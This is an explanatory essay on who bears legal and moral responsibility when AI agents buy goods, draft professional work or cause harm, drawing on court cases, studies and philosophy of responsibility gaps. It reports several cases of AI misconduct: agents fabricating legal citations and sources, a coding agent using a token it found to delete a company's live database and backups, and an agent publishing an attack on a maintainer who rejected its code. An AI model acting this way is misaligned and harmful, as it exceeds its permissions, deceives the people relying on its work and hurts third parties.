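A signed mandate is good evidence of what the buyer agreed to, but that evidence can also help the seller. If the manager signed for "one desk, up to $400, delivered by Friday", a desk that doesn't fit the alcove still meets every condition, and the shop can produce the manager's signature in a dispute. The firm should therefore word the mandate more carefully than a casual instruction and include any requirement that it would return a desk for failing to meet.

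### When an unwanted purchase still binds the buyer

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The office manager gave the agent a card and told it to buy furniture, so a court would probably attribute its orders to the firm.

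Suppose the agent orders twelve desks instead of two. The state law's rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, if that software gave them no chance to correct it. A shopper who types 12 instead of 2 on a website with no confirmation page might be able to use this rule, but the firm can't, because its own agent made the mistake.

Ordinary contract law may release a buyer from a mistaken purchase if the seller knew about the mistake. This rule is hard to apply when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that automated systems had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate, and that the exchange had then reversed. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the trading program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held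 that the exchange had broken its contract. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent because nobody wrote down in advance how it would choose.

A private spending limit may not protect the firm either. If a human buyer ignored a $500 limit that the shop didn't know about, the law would often still hold the firm to the order, because the firm had made the buyer appear to have authority. Courts haven't settled whether this reasoning applies to software. The firm would have a better argument if the limit were in a mandate that the shop could read.

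Payment rules protect buyers against theft more than against poor choices. American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit, which hardly describes an agent using a card that its firm gave it. The federal rules on debit cards protect only consumers, and they generally don't cover payments by someone the consumer gave the card to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop those payments. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, but if a fraudster hijacks an agent with text hidden on a web page, the buyer can at least argue that nobody authorised the fraudster.

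According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet preserves existing card protections "for eligible disputes". A buyer can therefore still dispute a charge for a desk that never arrives, but shouldn't expect the bank to refund a desk just because the agent chose badly. Under OpenAI's payment standard, the shop and its payment processor remain responsible for refunds and disputed charges, so the buyer's complaint goes to them.

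Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover goods made to order or hotel bookings for particular dates. It also doesn't cover businesses, so the accountancy firm would depend on the supplier's returns policy, as American consumers generally do. The simplest protection is for the office manager to approve only suppliers that accept returns. Fewer orders would then be worth checking in advance.

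### Whether a shop may refuse the agent

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop through a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity beforehand that it would not authorise the product. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

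In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court set that order aside on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

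The same court had ruled the other way in 2016, according to Mondaq, holding that Power Ventures broke the anti-hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop, even though users had shared their passwords with it. The court saw the cases as different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

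Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court has decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. Amazon may still be able to sue for breach of its terms of service. The court noted that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so Meta may not be able to use Perplexity's defence.

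The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. It limits one way to take legal action over agents that get through, but Amazon can still try to block them by technical means. If an agent enters a shop as its user's tool, as the court reasoned, the user may find it harder to disown what the agent buys there, although the court didn't rule on contracts.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person may use an account through software. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let a software agent do what she is already allowed to do herself. The agent acts in her name, and she can withdraw its authority at any time. The right wouldn't allow an agent to get around security systems or collect other people's data.

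Their economic model has three parties: the user, the agent's developer and the platform. Each invests before knowing how they will share the gains. If the platform can exclude agents at will, the other two risk losing their investment. For example, the accountancy firm might spend weeks setting up its agent to use one supplier's website, only for the supplier to block it or demand a fee. Expecting this, the firm and the developer invest too little. An unconditional right for users to send agents removes that threat, but then the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as overloaded servers or leaks of private data.

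Zhang and Xu favour a compromise called certified delegation. A platform would have to admit any agent that met set standards, such as clear authorisation from the user, records that others can audit, and limits on how often it contacts the site. The platform could still turn away other agents. In their simulations this wastes less value than either extreme, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate the effects of a real dispute. The advantage also depends on certifiers being able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones at a reasonable cost. Where other people's privacy or the platform's security matters most, leaving the decision to the platform can be the better option in the model.

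Under such a scheme, Amazon couldn't have refused Comet's assistant merely because it was automated, and Perplexity probably couldn't have kept it unlabelled.

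## Signing professional work that an agent produced

A mistake in an accountancy firm's report can be harder to undo than the purchase of a desk, which a shop will usually take back. The client may have borrowed money based on the report before anyone finds the mistake. It can't easily check the figures itself, since it is paying the firm to do that, so it relies on the senior accountant's signature.

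### What the signer promises

Senior professionals have long signed work that somebody else drafted. The signer promises that the work is competent, that somebody has checked it, and that the signer will defend it if a client or a court asks. Clients rarely mind that somebody else drafted it, because the signer isn't claiming to have written it.

A professional who signs work still has a duty to defend it when an agent wrote the draft. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, explains in a guide for law firms that a lawyer who signs a filing in an American court is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it.

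An accountant can vouch for a junior's competence more easily than an agent's. When a junior drafts the report, the accountant knows how the junior's last five reports turned out. An agent's record is a weaker guide to its next task, because its performance can vary a lot between tasks that look alike. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) they were given in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. An accountant who has seen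 an agent reconcile bank statements perfectly therefore knows little about how well it accounts for leases.

Using an agent most weakens the promise that somebody has checked the work. People used to do a lot of checking as they drafted, without thinking of it as checking. A junior who listed the client's vans, for example, would have opened the files to find the purchase date and found a lease instead. When an agent writes the draft, it's possible that nobody at the firm has opened any of the client's documents.

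Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told the trade publication CFO Dive that firms must review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That is a sensible minimum, but an agent that can't find a source may invent one in the correct format, whereas an intern will usually leave a gap or ask for help.

### Invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material an AI system made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held 2,334 decisions in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

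Many of the entries record only a warning. Vaquill reviewed the American entries in October and found that 587 involved a lawyer, and 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 with a monetary amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

Cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because older decisions are still being added. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of the additions dated from before the fourth quarter. The database also can't include inventions that nobody caught, a limit that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls "somewhat chilling".

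The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she used AI to draft a brief that cited four cases that don't exist. When a federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases before admitting that she had used AI and couldn't find the four. The federal court fined her $7,500. The suspension also punished her for neglecting other clients, so it isn't the usual penalty for four false citations, but her attempts to hide the problem clearly made her case worse.

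Anyone could have caught the four invented cases in a few minutes by typing each citation into CourtListener, a free database. But someone had to read the seven real cases to discover that the brief misrepresented them. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, adds that a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to find out whether a case is still good law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice that a brief has left out the client's best argument. Tests of AI-written briefs have found that even the strongest models sometimes make this mistake. As models invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that take a skilled person's time to find.

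Lack of time may reduce the penalty for signing unchecked work, but it doesn't remove the duty to check. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

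### Deloitte's refund

A large firm can fail the same simple check. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed that Deloitte's July 2025 report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes.

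A welfare academic contacted a journalist, who alerted DEWR to the errors. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract.

Searching a library catalogue for each title would have exposed the invented works, and searching the judgment for the quoted words would have shown that they weren't there. The department told CFO Dive that the substance of the review still stood, which may be right, since a finding can be correct even if a source cited for it is invented. But a reader who discovers one invented source no longer knows which other statements anyone checked. This was an independent assurance review, so the department had paid mostly for checking.

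### More drafts than people can review

Agents produce drafts faster than people can check them, and the best evidence for this comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise.

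Human review didn't keep up with total submissions, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of submissions that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that people still commented on about two-thirds more submissions than before, but the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

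Much of the extra work may also never reach a customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew overall, but total use of them didn't.

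Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the firm's finished reports depend equally on drafts (*D*) and review (*R*), and both start at 1. With that elasticity,

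finished work = (½ × *D*⁻³ + ½ × *R*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If an agent doubles the drafts and review stays the same, finished work rises by 21%. With unlimited drafts and the same review, it would rise by only 26%. To double its finished work, the firm would have to double both drafts and review.

The estimate from Demirer and colleagues can't show that review alone is the bottleneck, because the equal weights are invented and the human stages in software include launching a product as well as reviewing it. The evidence from He and colleagues is more direct, though it comes from one company. At the accountancy firm, the agent might draft ten reports in a day, but the senior accountant couldn't honestly sign that many.

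### What a low reversal rate can mean

The flat reversal rate in the study by He and colleagues could mean that review still works, or that fewer people are looking for mistakes. Suppose two firms each produce 1,000 draft reports, 100 of which contain a serious error. At the first firm, reviewers stop 80 of the bad drafts, and clients notice errors in 10 of the 20 they receive. At the second, reviewers stop only 20, and clients notice errors in 10 of the 80 they receive. Both firms withdraw 10 reports, about 1% of what they sent, but the first firm's clients still have 10 reports with undiscovered errors, while the second firm's have 70.

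There is some reason to think the software company was doing well. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and the automated reviewers may have caught many errors. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

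Human review is thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted submissions than of other submissions, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted submissions and to 46% for the others. Longer submissions could partly explain the fall, but each line still gets less attention.

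An accountancy firm should be even less reassured by a low reversal rate, because a leased van wrongly listed as owned causes no trouble until a lender asks who owns it. Each month, the firm could have someone recheck in full a randomly chosen signed report that they didn't work on. If these checks find errors that no client has reported, the low rate was a sign that reports were getting little review.

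### Testing understanding

Asking who wrote a text is less useful for professional work than for student essays, because somebody else has often written the professional's draft. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require a video for each submission in which an author explains the work. The rules also limit each author to five submissions and make submissions public under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but the programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

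The limit forces prolific authors to choose which papers to put their names on. It hasn't reduced the total number of submissions. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as at each of the two previous conferences. The video is some evidence that at least one author can explain the paper, but it doesn't show that the proof is correct. An author could also read out a script that an AI system wrote, though this would be harder to do when answering live questions.

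Florida's Supreme Court chose a different test. According to UNC Law Library, it changed the state's court rules in May 2026 to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This test also doesn't depend on who or what wrote the document, but a lawyer could meet it without understanding the argument.

The accountancy firm can use both tests. The senior accountant first confirms which checks somebody has made. Then, with the draft closed, the partner spends ten minutes asking the accountant which figure matters most to the client, what document supports it and what would change the conclusion. An accountant who expected to explain why the vans counted as assets would have looked for proof of purchase and found none.

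### Signing the client's report

Suppose the report's conclusions depend on eight figures, which are based on 200 ledger entries and 12 references to tax rules. The junior who used to draft such reports now helps to check them. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its instructions and files | Junior | 1 hour |
| Recompute the eight main figures | Senior accountant | 2 hours |
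| Look up all 12 references | Junior | 1 hour |
| Trace 30 of the 200 ledger entries | Junior | 1.5 hours |
| Read the whole report and answer the partner's questions | Senior accountant | 1 hour |

The accountant should recompute the main figures from the client's own documents, since starting from the agent's spreadsheet would reproduce its mistakes, including the one about the vans. To check total assets, the accountant should find a document proving that the client owns each large item. The accountant should also ask the client to confirm the lists of assets and debts, because checking the figures in a draft won't reveal an asset or debt that the agent left out.

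The junior should look up every reference, since each takes about five minutes and a single invented one can discredit the whole report. For the ledger entries, a random sample is good enough. If ten of the 200 entries are wrong, a sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance is 28%. Because a sample is likely to miss rare errors, the accountant has to check anything large separately. If the sample contains an error, the junior should find the cause and check every entry it could have affected.

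The report should then disclose that an agent drafted it, that the accountant recomputed the main figures, and that the firm traced 30 of the 200 entries. These details are more useful to the client than a line about "AI assistance", because they show which parts to treat with caution. Disclosure doesn't excuse an error, and whether the client should pay less is a separate question about billing. If someone finds a mistake after the report has gone out, the accountant should tell the client immediately. Vaquill quotes two American appeals courts, one of which would probably have punished lawyers less severely, and the other of which might have, if the lawyers had been more open about their false citations.

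The accountant should refuse to sign if a main figure has no source document, if they can't explain a conclusion without asking the agent, or if the sample contains an error and there's no time to look for others. They should also refuse if the subject is outside their competence, since they wouldn't recognise a mistake. Sometimes they can remove the section that nobody could verify and sign the rest. The partner has to accept that refusals will make some reports late, or the accountant will take the blame for a system they can't change.

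### Does checking cancel the saving?

This checking takes time, but the firm can still save both time and money by using the agent. For example, if the junior used to spend 14 hours drafting a report at $50 an hour, and the senior accountant spent two hours reviewing it at $120 an hour, the report cost $940. With the agent, it takes them six and a half hours and costs $535, plus the developer's charge for the agent. The firm saves over nine hours, and about $400 before that charge.

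The firm saves much less if the senior accountant does everything, which would cost $780. Even when the work is shared, each report now takes three hours of the senior accountant's time instead of two. With 12 hours a week for such work, the accountant could sign four reports instead of six. Each report is cheaper with the agent, but the firm will produce fewer of them unless it finds another qualified reviewer.

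The firm could save a further $485 per report by skipping the checks. But if the checks catch 80% of errors like the one about the vans, which cost the client $30,000, they are worth doing as long as more than about one draft in 50 contains such an error. Skipping them would also break the firm's promise to the client, even if nothing went wrong.

Checking takes little effort here because looking up a tax rule is much easier than finding the right one. The objection is much stronger for matters of judgement. If the client also wants to know whether to buy its vans or keep leasing them, the accountant can't check the agent's advice without thinking the question through, which is most of the work of writing it. The firm may as well let the agent prepare the tables and have the accountant write the advice.

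## Who deserves blame when an agent goes wrong

The client who lost $30,000 on the report about the vans may get the money back from the firm's insurer and still want to know whose fault it was. Payment doesn't settle that, because an insurer can pay for harm that was nobody's fault, and a person who is at fault may be unable to pay. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong, and they can lose their reputation or job as a result. After an agent fails, people may excuse everyone because the machine did it, or blame whoever worked most closely with it, but both responses are often mistakes.

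### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for letting everybody off in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned machines that learn from experience. Applied to AI agents, it goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Agents sometimes cause harm when no person had enough control and foresight.
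3. An agent can't deserve blame itself.
4. So agents sometimes cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is harmless. Few people would reject the third premise, because blaming software seems pointless. Most of the dispute is about the other two.

An accident in April 2026 shows why the second premise is tempting. Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it had a problem with its login details. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume. PocketOS lost its live database and the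 backups, and Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later. Cursor had supplied the agent, which used a model from Anthropic, and a company called Railway had supplied the storage.

As far as Crane's account shows, nobody at any of these four companies wanted the agent to delete the database. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) call this distributed causation, meaning that no single actor controls every link in the chain, and add that agents act faster than people can intervene. But they also argue that a machine's apparent decision always comes from objectives, permissions and a deployment that people chose, and that calling the system "autonomous" draws attention away from those choices.

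Both claims can be true, and together they weaken the second premise. People can deserve blame for their part in a chain of events even if they didn't control all of it. Someone left a working token where the agent could find it, and someone kept the backups where the same accident could destroy them. Whether either person was careless depends on what they knew, but not controlling the agent doesn't excuse how someone stored a token.

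Similarly, an office manager who took no precautions can't escape blame by saying they didn't foresee the particular mistake. If each of the accountancy firm's forty equipment orders has a 2% chance of being wrong, nobody can predict which order will fail, but there is a 55% chance that at least one will.

A lack of control also does not excuse someone who chose it. Undark (2026) describes an agent, built on a platform called OpenClaw, that submitted code to Matplotlib, a free programming library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the code. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That may be accurate, but the owner had decided how much oversight there would be, much as the drunk driver in the earlier discussion of tracing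 had decided to drink.

The second premise is still true in some cases. The firm might give its agent the van leases, test it on ten old reports and allow the senior accountant enough time to check the draft. If the agent then misreads one lease in a way that nobody had seen before, and the accountant misses the error despite a reasonable check, the client loses money even though nobody has done anything wrong. Such cases will be rarer than people who deploy agents like to suggest, because in most of the failures in hiring, buying and professional work described so far, someone failed to take an available precaution.

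### Four gaps instead of one

When an agent fails, there may be no one to blame, and other kinds of responsibility may be missing too. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four such gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The hiring examples below are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who fairly deserves blame | An agent that passed careful tests rejects people for a reason nobody anticipated |
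| Moral accountability | A person who can explain to another what happened and why | The partner can't tell an applicant why the agent ranked her 21st |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A government department can't explain how its agent shortlists civil servants |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | The developer and the employer each assume that the other has tested for discrimination |

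Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that these gaps have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, and that even software that doesn't learn can produce them. Matthias's argument covers only the first gap. Finding a culprit doesn't close the others, since a partner who admits carelessness may still not know why the agent ranked the applicant 21st. The gap in active responsibility is the most useful for a firm to look for, because it exists before anyone is harmed.

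### Critics of the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that new technology creates a gap. He treats responsibility as a set of practices flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. People respond to wrongdoing by condemning someone, but also by demanding reasons and correcting behaviour. On this view, the first premise is too narrow, because a person may owe an explanation for something they didn't foresee. The third premise also looks less important if people can respond to a machine's faults by correcting it.

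This works fairly well for an agent that buys. If it orders twelve desks instead of two, the partner can ask the office manager what happened, and the manager can lower the card's limit, all without condemning anyone. It works less well for an agent that hires. If a rejected applicant demands a reason and the partner can only reply that the agent ranked her low, she still doesn't know why. Correcting the agent will help the next applicant, but not her. Correcting software also isn't blaming it, so Tigard shows that people can do a lot without blame, but doesn't show that someone always deserves it.

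In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about such gaps exactly when they occur, which casts doubt on the second premise for much the same reason as the stored token does. He also asks why the gaps would matter, which challenges the assumption that the conclusion is bad news but doesn't dispute any of the premises. Plenty of harm has no culprit, after all, and people mostly cope by repairing the damage and making it less likely to happen again.

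Königs seems to be right about purchases, since a firm that gets its money back and changes the agent's instructions has lost little by not having a culprit. Hiring is harder. Harm to an applicant differs from harm caused by bad weather because the employer chose the process and benefits from it. If nobody at the firm risks blame, nobody has much reason to read the rejected applications. A fine could provide a reason, which supports Königs, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it what had happened to her.

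Maximilian Kiener accepts, for the sake of argument, that the responsibility gap exists, and asks whether a person can close it by choice. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), he compares taking responsibility to giving consent, where saying the words changes what people owe one another. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener rejects this proposal. He thinks people can instead make themselves *answerable*, even after the harm, so that others may demand an explanation from them.

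Kiener therefore keeps all the premises about blame but denies that a person needs control and foresight to become answerable. Professional signatures already work roughly this way. One of the Delaware lawyers discussed earlier took responsibility for the errors in a last-minute brief and escaped a fine. The owner of the OpenClaw agent wrote anonymously, which did much less to make them answerable, because an anonymous person is hard to question.

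An office manager can easily take responsibility for a bad purchase, because the explanation is short and the desks can be returned. In hiring, the partner can promise to answer every rejected applicant, but the promise means little if the partner can't find out how the agent ranked them. Taking responsibility in Kiener's sense must also be voluntary, so the partner can't make a junior employee do it by telling them to "take ownership" of the shortlist.

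Baum, Kiener and colleagues drop the requirement of choice for the person an agent works for, the principal. They argue that the principal is answerable for what the agent does even when not at fault, because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, with responsibility lying in a different place for each.

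In the case of the vans, the specification failed if nobody told the agent that only owned vehicles count as assets. If the partner stated the rule but the office manager left it out of the agent's settings, the translation failed. If the rule was in the settings and the agent ignored it, compliance failed, and the developer has to explain why. Inspection failed when the senior accountant missed the error. The partner has to answer to the client in all four cases but deserves blame in only some.

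This reply is the most convincing because it distinguishes having someone to question from having someone to blame, which the gap argument treats as the same. The client can always have someone to question, but whether anyone is to blame depends on what people did, and sometimes nobody did anything wrong.

### Blaming the nearest person

That answer is unsatisfying, and a company may lose a customer over it, so it is strongly tempted to find a culprit anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to mean a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

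One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors. But they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because of automation, which then returned control to them in the middle of a confusing emergency.

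The pilots did make mistakes, so the case shows that a person can be at fault and still take far more than their share of the blame. Elish's evidence consists of a few well-documented accidents, so it shows how this happens but not how often. It also doesn't show that the person closest to the machine is innocent. An accountant who signs a report without reading it can't avoid blame by claiming to be a crumple zone.

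### Answering for a decision without making it

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) suggests that some ordinary jobs now put people in this position every day. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. In interviews of about 90 minutes at the participants' workplaces, they asked who made each decision, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it was wrong. They found that AI systems had three roles.

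For six doctors, the system was an *assistant*. It flagged possible problems on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor made the decision and was responsible for it.

For five bank employees, the system was an *arbiter*. It approved or refused loans, and the employees had to explain the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could only say that he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the system had missed something important in these cases, but they had few ways to add that information or change the result.

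For five people who worked in or under management, the system was a *manager*. It set shifts or recommended candidates, and people had to justify not following its recommendations. A director of recruitment said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the problem of workers still answering for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI system. It was clearest among the bank employees. The recruitment director's remark points to a related danger, which is that following the agent becomes the safe course if people who overrule it always have to explain themselves and people who follow it into a mistake never do. This is another reason for the accountancy firm to ask the partner to justify some of the names left unchanged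 on a shortlist, as well as the changes.

Interviews with sixteen people can't show how common any of this is. All the arbiters were in finance and all the assistants in healthcare, so some of the differences may come from the industry rather than the system's role. The researchers didn't interview the customers, the developers or the executives who bought the systems. Most of the systems, such as those that scored loan applications, also did narrower work than the agents discussed here, though the person who has to explain the result would be in much the same position.

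In a longer study, *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) found a similar problem and followed what people did about it. They combined separate fieldwork at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. Each researcher observed one of the organisations for about 31 to 180 days, and together they held roughly 140 interviews and informal conversations. In all three places, an AI tool had taken over a decision that experts used to make. The experts couldn't easily overrule it but still had to present the result to clients.

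The bank introduced its tool in 2017. A loan consultant entered the customer's details and clicked a button marked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons that often puzzled the consultants. One consultant had seen the tool reject someone with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation".

Consultants worried that customers would see no point in talking to them if a machine made the decisions, so many turned the screen away and gave their own reasons. When the tool's reason made no sense to them, some told the customer about a new income threshold or a bad credit history, because those were common reasons for a refusal. In one meeting the researcher observed, a customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

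The consultant didn't refuse the loan, so the consultant isn't to blame for the refusal. But the consultant deserves some blame for giving the customer an explanation without knowing whether it was true. The bank does too, because it required an explanation from people who didn't have one. A customer who believes the explanation may waste months trying to correct a credit record that didn't cause the refusal.

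The other two groups saw the same clients repeatedly. The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company first gave vague answers about the colour of the seeds, but as clients kept asking questions, they started to use the tool's output in their explanations. Bank customers mostly applied once or a few times over several years, and an unconvinced customer tended to go to another bank instead of arguing, so the consultants got little feedback. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), the researchers' article for managers, stresses that employees often don't fully understand the decisions they have to defend.

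The fieldwork goes much deeper than interviews, but it covers three organisations that differ in many ways besides how often experts meet their clients. The researchers also selected these organisations after noticing that they shared this problem, so the study can't show how common the problem is across workplaces. The study measures success by whether clients understood and accepted a decision. A good explainer could persuade a client to accept a bad decision, which would strengthen the explainer's authority without making the decision fairer.

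People may also misjudge how much they decided themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Each of five choices had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured. On the four analytical choices, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

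None of these specialists did anything wrong, because every option was reasonable. But an accountant who sincerely says "I made that judgement" may be mistaken, and a firm that wants to know who decided should check the record of the work as well as ask the person who signed it.

### One name or the whole system

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published an international panel's views on whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts who replied agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

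Most of those in the majority feared that companies would use an agent's autonomy as an excuse to avoid blame. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, warned that describing agents as making decisions makes it easier for firms and governments to "launder responsibility". Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from their decisions. Among those who disagreed, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argued that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions but thought doing so might be fine elsewhere.

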